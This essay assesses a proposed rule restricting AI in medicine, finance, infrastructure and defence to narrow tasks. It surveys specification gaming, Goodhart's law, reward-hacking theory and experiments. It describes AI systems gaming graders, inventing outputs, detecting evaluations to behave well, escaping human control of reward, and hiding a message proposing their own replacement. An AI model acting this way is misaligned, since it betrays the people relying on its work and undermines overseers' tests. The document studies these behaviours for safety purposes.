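# Requiring narrow AI tasks instead of open-ended optimization in medicine, finance, infrastructure and defence

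## What would a rule requiring narrow tasks demand, and who wants one?

A narrow-task rule is a proposed safety requirement for artificial intelligence in medicine, finance, infrastructure and defence, where a bad decision can kill people or ruin them. Under such a rule, an AI system could classify or rank cases within fixed limits. Developers could not use a system that learns by trial and error to take whatever actions raise a score. The rule is meant to prevent a well-documented kind of failure, in which a system reaches the numerical target its designers set without doing what they wanted.

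A hospital might buy either of two systems. One reads chest scans and labels each immediate, today or routine, and can produce nothing else. The other earns a reward whenever the average hospital stay gets shorter, and it has access to the booking system, the bed plan and the discharge paperwork. The hospital wants patients to recover sooner, but it has asked for fewer days in bed because software can count days. Length of stay is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Faster test results would shorten stays, but so would sending patients home before they are well or turning away those likely to need a bed for a month, and the system would earn the same reward in each case.

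Researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the block and placing it, which is difficult, the arm earned the reward by flipping it over so that its bottom face was in the air.

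Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which did its job. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to sit above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget a condition like these. A stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the wording of the objective matters more as algorithms improve.

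The narrow-task rule limits what a system can do in pursuit of a bad objective, instead of trying to improve the objective. It also relies on small tasks being easier to state. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a Georgetown University policy centre, uses the example of picking out the picture tiles that contain a traffic light. A designer can describe that task fairly precisely, which isn't possible for many other tasks.

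### Classifying, ranking and learning from reward

Developers would normally build the scan sorter with supervised learning. They would collect a fixed set of examples with the answers attached, say 50,000 old scans and the class a radiologist gave each one, and adjust the model until its answers matched. A ranking system reorders a list, usually by scoring each item and sorting the items by score. A hospital could use one to decide which scan the radiologist opens first. Developers can train rankers on recorded answers too.

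In reinforcement learning (RL), a system isn't shown the correct action. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Its actions also change the situations it faces later. For example, if it assigns a hospital bed this morning, that bed is not free this afternoon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the target of RL as the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards given less weight. When there are very many possible actions and nobody has listed them, pursuing this target becomes open-ended optimization, which is a search for the highest-scoring plan.

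Most large AI models are now trained with both imitation and reward. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes the usual method. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. They then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach it to act through software tools, and to train it to win the approval of human raters. A rule that allowed only supervised learning would therefore bar these models from the hospital, even for sorting scans into three classes.

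### Outputs, training or authority

That last case shows why it matters what a restriction applies to. An output restriction limits what a system may produce, for instance to one of three classes. A training restriction limits how developers may build it, for instance to supervised learning. An authority restriction governs what happens to the output, for instance by barring any action until a clinician decides. A hospital system can satisfy any one of these restrictions and break the other two.

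| Hospital system | Output: three classes only | Training: supervised only | Authority: a clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter trained on radiologists' labels; a radiologist reads every scan | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| The same sorter, but "routine" sends the patient home automatically | Satisfies | Satisfies | Breaks |
| Sorter trained by RL to shorten stays; a radiologist reads every scan | Satisfies | Breaks | Satisfies |
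| Model trained to imitate doctors' notes, which drafts free-form treatment plans; a doctor approves each | Breaks | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Stay-shortening system that acts on its own | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

The RL-trained sorter is the difficult case. It looks exactly like the label-trained sorter on the radiologist's screen because both use the same three labels. But if patients whose borderline scans are labelled "routine" tend to leave earlier, training will push the model towards that label, whatever the scan shows. Limiting the output to three classes leaves little room for inventive strategies, but it doesn't prevent this one.

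### Who wants to restrict what

The best-known proposals to restrict AI agents respond to a fear that people could lose control of very capable systems altogether, which is a larger danger than a gamed hospital target. The proposals differ in what they would restrict.

The strictest proposal, made by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), would ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to favour those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon (how far ahead the planner looks). Michael Cohen discussed this definition on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a doctor who has time for only one test before treatment and so plans over two stages.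 Cohen and colleagues are worried about agents that plan much further ahead than that, and far more effectively than people do.

Cohen and colleagues argue that if people can withhold an agent's reward, an agent built to maximise that reward has a strong incentive to take this control away from them, given the opportunity. Ordinary product safety would deal with this by testing, but they think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. Cohen explained why in the interview. A genuine test of whether an agent would escape human control has to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. A fake chance is safe, but the test is informative only if the agent believes the chance is real. An agent that recognises the fake will behave well, because it has to pass the test to be deployed. We therefore couldn't use years of good results from agents that were fooled to predict how the first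 agent to recognise the fake would behave.

So the controls have to come before the system exists. The article calls for stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and Cohen and colleagues add mandatory reporting. Cohen suggests measuring capability by the amount of computation used in training, but called this measure crude and declined to give a number. Cohen also makes two large concessions in the interview. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, however good the imitation, and some reinforcement learning would be harmless by Cohen's own reasoning. For example, Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room in separate episodes and earns no reward for what happens after the door opens. Cohen accepts that the ban would still cover some safe systems, because nobody yet knows how to draw the line tightly.

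Others have repeated the warning without calling for a ban. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the proposal and advises "great caution".

Very little of this applies to a hospital's small bed-planning program trained by RL. The program cannot distinguish a test from a working day, so the hospital can test it. A general-purpose model behind a hospital's narrow interface is different. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it.

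Bengio himself would prefer to build AI that is not an agent. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness (a preference for some states of the world over others) and intelligence. They claim that loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has no goals and very few affordances. One component generates causal explanations of the data. A second weighs those explanations by plausibility and returns the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

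The paper treats ordinary classifiers as safe, with a qualification that matters in medicine. By its definition, a classifier has no goal if its training simply rewards it for assigning high probability to the correct class. A classifier trained to count errors on a chosen class double does have a preference. Hospitals have good reason to want this weighting in a model that sorts scans, because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. Read strictly, the definition would therefore put a sensible triage model slightly outside what the paper treats as safe.

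The 2026 version makes the idea a condition on training. Bengio and colleagues call training "consequence-invariant" when it depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, and never on what happened after someone used the model's predictions. This excludes RL that rewards preferred future states of the world. It also excludes some supervised learning. For example, a hospital would break the condition if it retrained its scan sorter every year on records that the sorter's own labels had shaped.

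In return, the approach comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The reasoning is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, few possible predictors make them, and nothing in the training steers towards those few. The proof covers danger from the predictor's own hidden goals, but does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or deliberate misuse. One necessary step, converting raw text into statements marked either as fact or as somebody's claim, so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system.

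Both papers acknowledge that a harmless predictor can also become part of a harmful system. Suppose the hospital asked a Scientist AI every night which discharges would shorten stays the most, acted on the answers, and fed the results into the next night's question. The hospital would have rebuilt the stay-shortening system, but because the Scientist AI itself satisfies the training restriction, only an authority restriction would prevent this.

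*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting agents' authority by regulating the number of steps they may take on their own, however their developers made them. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues that training computation is a poor guide to danger now that agents do so much of their reasoning while they run. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of consecutive steps before a person must intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit would rise gradually, with agents allowed to take *T* steps once there was sufficient evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk.

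Checking all sequences is difficult because twenty permitted actions allow 160,000 possible sequences of four steps and 512 billion of nine. Evidence beyond the first few steps would have to come from samples, and a system that searches for high scores may well settle on a sequence that nobody sampled. Osogami also suggests writing the step limit into the agent's own objective. That seems unwise if the worry is that agents exploit their objectives, and a counter outside the agent would be safer. Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research and concedes that it does not yet address several agents that cooperate by chance.

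In the same year, Boddy and Joseph proposed in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* to measure and control agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

None of these proposals is quite the narrow-task rule. Cohen and colleagues would not restrict a weak RL system. Bengio and colleagues say that narrow agents, such as a program that drives a car, might operate safely if their abilities are limited enough. Osogami would allow RL in a hospital as long as a person stepped in often enough. Anyone who wants to forbid RL in hospitals, banks or power grids can still use the mechanism they describe, in which a system pursues its stated objective at the expense of the intended one. But the case for forbidding it there has to rest on this gaming and how often it does harm, not on the threat of extinction.

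Regulators in these sectors mostly ask what a product is for and how well it performs, and leave the learning method to its maker. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts systems largely by intended purpose. Aviation is an exception, because its first machine-learning standard covers only supervised learning. The usual approach has an obvious strength, since a supervised model that misses tumours is worse for patients than an RL-trained one that finds them.

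A narrow-task rule is worth its drawbacks only if it meets four conditions. First, it must reduce specification gaming more than performance checks on the forbidden systems would. Second, lawmakers must be able to define it precisely enough to determine whether a sorter with three classes is still narrow when it has three hundred. Third, inspectors must be able to verify compliance, even though two sorters with different training may look identical in use. Fourth, the rule must last after a rival hospital, bank or army discovers that the forbidden kind of system works better.

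## Why might a bounded classifier game its target less than a system trained by RL?

The first condition, that the rule must reduce specification gaming, is partly a mathematical question. A theoretical case for the rule can start from what each kind of training rewards or from how many options a system has, and these two starting points lead to different rules.

### What training rewards

In supervised learning, developers adjust a model *f* to minimise its average loss over a fixed collection *D* of scans *x* with correct labels *y*. The loss grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. An RL system follows a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations, actions and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward, where each reward is multiplied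 by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay.

| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Choose *f* to minimise E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)] | Choose π to maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] |
| What the average E runs over | Pairs (*x*, *y*) from the fixed collection *D* | Trajectories that π itself produces |

In supervised learning, calling one scan "routine" has no effect on the other scans in *D* or on their labels. The model can lower its loss only by giving answers closer to the recorded ones. In RL, the policy's actions affect which situations enter the average. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write a policy's value as a sum over every pair of situation and action, where each term is the pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy brings it about, with later occasions discounted.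 The rewards are fixed, so training can raise the total only by making well-rewarded pairs more frequent. For the hospital system trained to shorten stays, those pairs could include refused admissions.

The contrast is less clear in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a deployed model can change the data it later receives, as when a recommendation system's suggestions alter users' habits. If developers retrain on that data, they create a feedback loop. The supervised objective does not reward the model for shifting the data, but it does not prevent the shift either.

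RL can also come very close to supervised learning. Suppose a classifier sees one scan, chooses one label and earns a point if the label matches the radiologist's. The same scans arrive whichever labels it chooses, so its average reward is its accuracy. A system has a direct incentive to change the world only if its developers score it on the consequences of its outputs, and they can use an RL algorithm without doing that.

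### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A supervised model is also trained on a proxy, because a radiologist's label only stands in for the patient's actual condition. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and restricting a model to a short list of outputs affects each one differently.

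Regressional failure is the mildest kind. An imperfect score combines the true value with some error, so the highest scores tend to be partly due to lucky errors. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post by Garrabrant that the paper expands, uses the example of height and basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who may be shorter. Limiting a system to a short list of outputs doesn't remove this problem, which arises whenever proxy and goal differ at all, but it does leave fewer lucky errors to pick.

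Extremal failure is more dangerous. A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may break down at extreme values of the proxy. Among the discharge plans that hospitals normally use, shorter stays may go with faster recovery. But a planner that can refuse admissions can cut stays to zero, where that relationship no longer holds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the same process in language models, where strong optimization pushes towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the scoring model. A short list of allowed outputs greatly reduces extremal failure, because a system limited to three labels cannot propose refusing admission, but it doesn't help with unusual inputs, such as scans from a new machine.

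Causal failure occurs when someone changes a proxy and the goal does not change with it. A teacher who alters test scores, for example, raises the measure without teaching anyone. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this problem goes away if one only selects existing cases with high scores and does not influence the scores. A sorter that decides which waiting patient's scan the radiologist opens first is only selecting. If the label "routine" sends the patient home, it becomes an intervention that directly shortens the stay. Restricting the sorter's authority therefore removes causal failure here, while limiting the number of labels it can output has little effect.

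Adversarial failure comes from other people or agents with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. A three-label sorter is just as exposed to this kind of failure. If clinics learn which words on a referral form produce the label "immediate", some will use them. The blog post's adversarial category also includes an AI that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. A short output list does help in that case, because it leaves the AI little to act with.

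### The best of ten and the best of a million

A simple model shows how the number of options matters. Each option has a true value drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Its proxy score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The system picks the option with the highest proxy score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for this case. On average, the true value equals the proxy score multiplied by the true values' share of the total variance. Here truth and error contribute equally to the variance, so the true value averages half the score. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, and the corresponding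 true value averages 1.09.

| Options searched | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

More searching always helps in this model, although searching 100,000 times as many options only triples the gain. The score becomes a less accurate forecast as the search grows, but picking the highest-scoring option is still the right choice. If every proxy failed this way, there would be little reason to forbid open-ended optimization.

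The result depends on extreme errors being rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of losses in financial markets, extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, a very high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent option. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the whole gain can then disappear, because as the required score rises, the average true value of the options that qualify returns to the average of all options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm. They also find that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution.

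Heavy tails also make a common safeguard ineffective. Developers who tune a language model by reward usually penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its output probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues show that the tuned model can earn an enormous average reward with almost no divergence. To raise the average by about 10, it can shift 1% of its probability onto outputs that score 1,000, or 0.001% onto outputs that score a million. The divergence shrinks towards zero as the scores get more extreme.

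Classifiers often have a bounded reward, which prevents any single error from being enormous. For example, a sorter might score 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. But developers can't always bound a reward safely. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent. If its developers cap the profits and losses that count toward its reward, the agent has no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

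It is unclear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues had one open model score 16,000 outputs from another, and the scores looked roughly normal. Light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is also independent of the true value, and they doubt that it is. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but only options of middling value have any error. Strong selection for high scores then picks almost only middling options, because no other option can score above its true value.

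### Rare exploits and short lists

Suppose one possible action in 10,000 is an exploit, which earns a top score without doing what anyone wants. A system that considers five actions drawn at random has a 0.05% chance of drawing an exploit (1 − 0.9999⁵). The chance rises to 50% at about 6,900 draws and 99.995% at 100,000. The system picks the action with the highest score, so it picks an exploit whenever it draws one.

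A system that made five fresh draws for each of 200,000 patients would still find an exploit about 100 times. RL adds to the danger because the high reward from an exploit makes that action more likely in the next trial. A fixed list of five outputs is better than five random draws if somebody has checked every item, but much worse if one of them is the exploit, as "routine" was for the sorter that earned its reward from short stays.

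KL divergence gives a rough measure of how much selection a list allows. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model produces *n* answers and a scoring model keeps the highest. The standard formula for the divergence between the kept answers and ordinary ones is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms. To derive it, let *u* be the fraction of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For ordinary answers *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of *n* it has density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula. It comes to 1.40 for ten answers, 5.91 for a thousand and 12.82 for a million.

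Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence. It is accurate when a model rarely repeats itself, but far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, even after a billion draws, because both outputs appear within the first few draws and later draws only repeat them.

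By the same reasoning, *k* equally likely outputs allow a divergence of at most log *k*. This limit is 1.10 for three labels, about the divergence produced by picking the best of seven free-form answers, and 5.70 for 300 labels, about the same as picking the best of 800. On this measure, a classifier with 300 classes is much less narrow than one with three, but still far narrower than a system that searches millions of plans.

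Rankings are harder to bound because twenty scans can go in about 2.4 quintillion orders, which puts the limit at about 42 (the natural logarithm of that number). A ranker that scores each scan separately and then sorts them never searches those orders, but one rewarded for what happens to the whole list has a reason to. The same is true of labels. Ten scans with three possible labels each allow 59,049 combinations, but supervised training judges each scan against its own label, so no combination earns anything extra. If a hospital rewards the sorter for the ward's average stay, the reward depends on the combination, and the sorter is in effect choosing among 59,049 outputs instead of three.

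### Overoptimization in practice

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized GPT-3-type language models against the proxies, by RL or by best-of-*n*, and scored the results with the gold model.

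The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- RL: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α reflects how fast the answers improve at the start, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's faults pull the score down. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β. It returns to zero, where the answers are no better than the original model's, at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

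Steady regressional error cannot make a gold score fall, as the first worked example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers move outside the range the proxy was trained to score. They found that larger proxies and more training data reduced the fall. They didn't expect their systems to be capable of adversarial failure, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

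Their comparison of the two methods matters most for the narrow-task rule. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so divergence is a poor way to compare the methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked similar. RL had a larger gap between the two scores early on but reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-*n* overoptimized even though it only chooses from a long list of answers and doesn't train the model that writes them.

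Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how the safe amount of selection depends on data. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Beyond the point where the two are about equal, further selection adds no benefit and risks harm. Extra data moves that point slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%, so a developer can't count on buying enough data to make strong optimization safe.

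### Can a narrow reward be safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that stay reliable however hard a system optimizes them. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so that switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, because a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worse for the owner.

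That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms on average, but its proxy score is only 0.9. A robot that cleans just the attic every time scores higher on the proxy, with 1, even though the owner gets only one clean room.

Their main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires the set of allowed policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy remains allowed after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Under those conditions, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

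The proof is easiest to follow if a policy can be chosen at random at the start and then kept. Suppose one hospital policy is best for both short stays and health, and another is worst for both. (If no policy is best for both, the two rewards already conflict.) Choosing between them at random can give any average result in between, depending on how often the best policy is chosen. Now suppose a third policy matches a mix that chooses the best policy 70% of the time on length of stay, but only a 40% mix on health. Switching from a 55% mix to this third policy shortens stays but worsens health, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mix on both measures, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

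Limiting a system to a finite list of policies helps because some unhackable proxy then exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Restricting it to high-scoring policies, or allowing only a little randomness, doesn't give this guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for the finite result. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy brings about each situation and action, must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a hospital could easily choose a different one.

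Skalse and colleagues write that if a "narrow task" reward is a proxy for broad human values, the two "will invariably be hackable". Their warning concerns a narrow reward, as when a hospital gives an agent broad access to its systems and rewards it only for shorter stays. The proposed rule instead narrows what the system can do, and their paper ends by recommending something similar, namely limiting the possible policies or the optimization. They also suggest avoiding reward maximisation, for instance by imitation or by quantilizers, which choose at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest.

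Restricting a sorter to three labels does not by itself exempt it from the theorem, because it can assign each label with any probability and so has infinitely many policies. The theorem also applies to supervised training. Accuracy against recorded labels is formally a reward for a one-step task, and unless it ranks every sorter exactly as patients' interests would, some sorter will be more accurate than another but worse for patients.

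The theorem also doesn't show how often this happens or how much it matters. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing reward would count as hackable because an agent could do more good by solving climate change, even though an agent is unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. The result rules out a guarantee of safety for almost any simplified reward, but a regulator can't use it to predict which systems will go wrong.

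### Limiting optimization itself

Maier and colleagues go further and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI, whatever the learning method. They argue that training never quite achieves its stated objective, because data and computing power are finite, and that the objective never quite captures what people want. Whether this second gap is harmless depends on the tails of its distribution, which nobody can measure because nobody can write down the true goal. Developers therefore can't know in advance when more optimization will start to do harm, so they should stop early or build models with less capacity.

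The argument is weak where it moves from not knowing the tails to treating the harmful case as a plausible default. Not knowing the tails doesn't make bad ones likely, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light ones. The argument is also weaker for narrow systems. A hospital can find out later whether patients whose scans its sorter labelled "routine" had emergencies, and so notice when the proxy stops working. It has no comparable check on an assistant meant to satisfy human preferences in general. Maier and colleagues don't say how much optimization is too much.

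Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something useful.

Both proposals would limit how hard a system searches, and neither would require supervised learning. There is evidence that avoiding RL isn't enough to prevent overoptimization. Direct alignment algorithms tune a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or the usual RL stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too, and that the curve Gao and colleagues found for RL fits them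 well.

The theory therefore supports limiting the number of options and the strength of selection, which a ban on RL would achieve only sometimes. Suppose a hospital uses a model trained purely by imitation to write 100,000 discharge plans, and a second supervised model to pick the plan with the shortest predicted stay. Both models comply with a supervised-only rule, but together they search so many plans that they would almost always find an exploit that occurs in one plan in 10,000. A sorter trained by RL to choose among three labels, earning a point for each match with a radiologist's label, would break the rule even though it has only three options to search.

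## What do experiments show about RL, supervised training and limited forms of RL?

The most direct evidence about RL comes from testing language models before and after RL training to improve their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks that a model could game and gave them to four pairs of open models. Each pair was a model and a version that its developers had trained further with RL.

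| Task | How a model could game it | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Send the link to a rating form less often to angry customers | Free text |
| Data entry | Invent a summary of an article whose file is empty | Commands and free text |
| Sales | Log invalid sales to reach a quota | Commands |
| Programming (an easy and a hard version) | Write code that passes a test containing a mistake | Code |
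| Email assistant | Hide a message that recommends a rival assistant | READ or IGNORE |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Pick the wrong answer that the grader favours | One listed answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick the misaligned action that earns a high reward | One listed answer |

The RL version gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. At those rates, a model that had gamed 10% of the time would now do so 13% to 27% of the time. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding tasks (programming and data entry), to about four times its earlier rate, and by 43% in the other five tasks.

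Developers use a lot of code in RL training, which may explain part of that gap. Ability also explains some of it, because the earlier models often made too little progress on data entry to reach the point where they could cheat. The rise therefore partly reflects greater competence. A rule that kept systems less capable would reduce gaming for the same reason, whatever learning method it required.

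The smallest increase came from comparing two OLMo models, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The earlier model had already learned to imitate reasoning written by two RL-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Its developers then combined RL with a method that tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Without the OLMo models, the smallest increase was 56%, for DeepSeek.

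The experiment had no group of models that received extra supervised training instead of RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gaming they saw in leading commercial models came from exploits that training had rewarded, and how much came from the style of reasoning models learn through RL. This matters for the narrow-task rule because, if faulty rewards caused the gaming, developers could repair the rewards and keep RL.

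The commercial models included Grok 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All of them gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least. Developers have since released newer models, but OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. It cites evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

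Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect than RL training. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Extra reasoning also reduced gaming on at least one task for every model, and both Claude models had their highest or joint-highest gaming rate with reasoning switched off.

Instructions helped more. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip an impossible data-entry task, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Forbidding the specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales task but reduced it less in the programming task, and a hospital could forbid only the exploits it had thought of.

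### Gaming from a short list of answers

The email task and the two multiple-choice tasks limited the model's final answer to a short list, as a narrow-task rule would. In one multiple-choice task, the researchers asked an ordinary knowledge question and mentioned that the grader would give the most points to a particular wrong answer. Across the commercial models, gaming was most common in this task, the sales task and the easy programming task. Limiting the answers did not prevent gaming, because the exploit was one of the listed answers.

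The email task is weaker evidence. The model acted as a user's email assistant and marked each message READ or IGNORE, and the user would not see ignored messages. In one message, a colleague suggested replacing either the model or the user's Slack assistant, a different program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often the model hid this message when it proposed replacing the model than when it proposed replacing the Slack assistant. But their instructions never mentioned a score, so the task may measure a preference for staying in use as much as specification gaming.

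A short list of allowed answers still limits the damage a model can do. An assistant with two possible answers can hide a message, but it cannot invent a sale or rewrite a test. The multiple-choice models also had information about the grader's preference only because the question included it. A model that sorts scans using only their pixels has no comparable information. A language model that reads referral letters might, and RL may make it more responsive to such clues. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that during RL aimed at improving capabilities, a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions.

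Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested a model much closer to a small classifier. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 multiplication questions by choosing among 100 two-digit numbers. They first trained it by supervised learning on a mixture of correct answers, many random answers and a few of the wrong answers that a faulty grader would later accept. They then applied RL with that grader, which accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. They kept the number of faults fixed and varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

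Before RL, an average of 12.8% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one question, RL reduced this share to 2.5% and raised the model's true accuracy from 44% to 97%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84%. The 16.0% is uncertain because one of the ten runs collapsed and pulled the average up. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

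This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question. When the grader rejects an answer on one question, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. Training on the 63 other questions therefore discourages a wrong answer that the grader accepts on only one, but not a wrong answer that it accepts on all of them. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters.

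RL on a fixed list of answers can reduce gaming as well as increase it. The hospital sorter rewarded for short stays is more prone to gaming, because answering "routine" shortens the stay for many patients. Li and colleagues also compared repairs to the grader and found that two repairs that removed the same number of faults could produce accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The faults to fix first are those that reward a mistake the model makes across many cases.

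### Supervised training on examples of gaming

A model can also learn reward hacking by imitation. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of harmless reward hacking, and the models then misbehaved in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider the paper's tests unrealistic, but other experiments suggest a similar effect.

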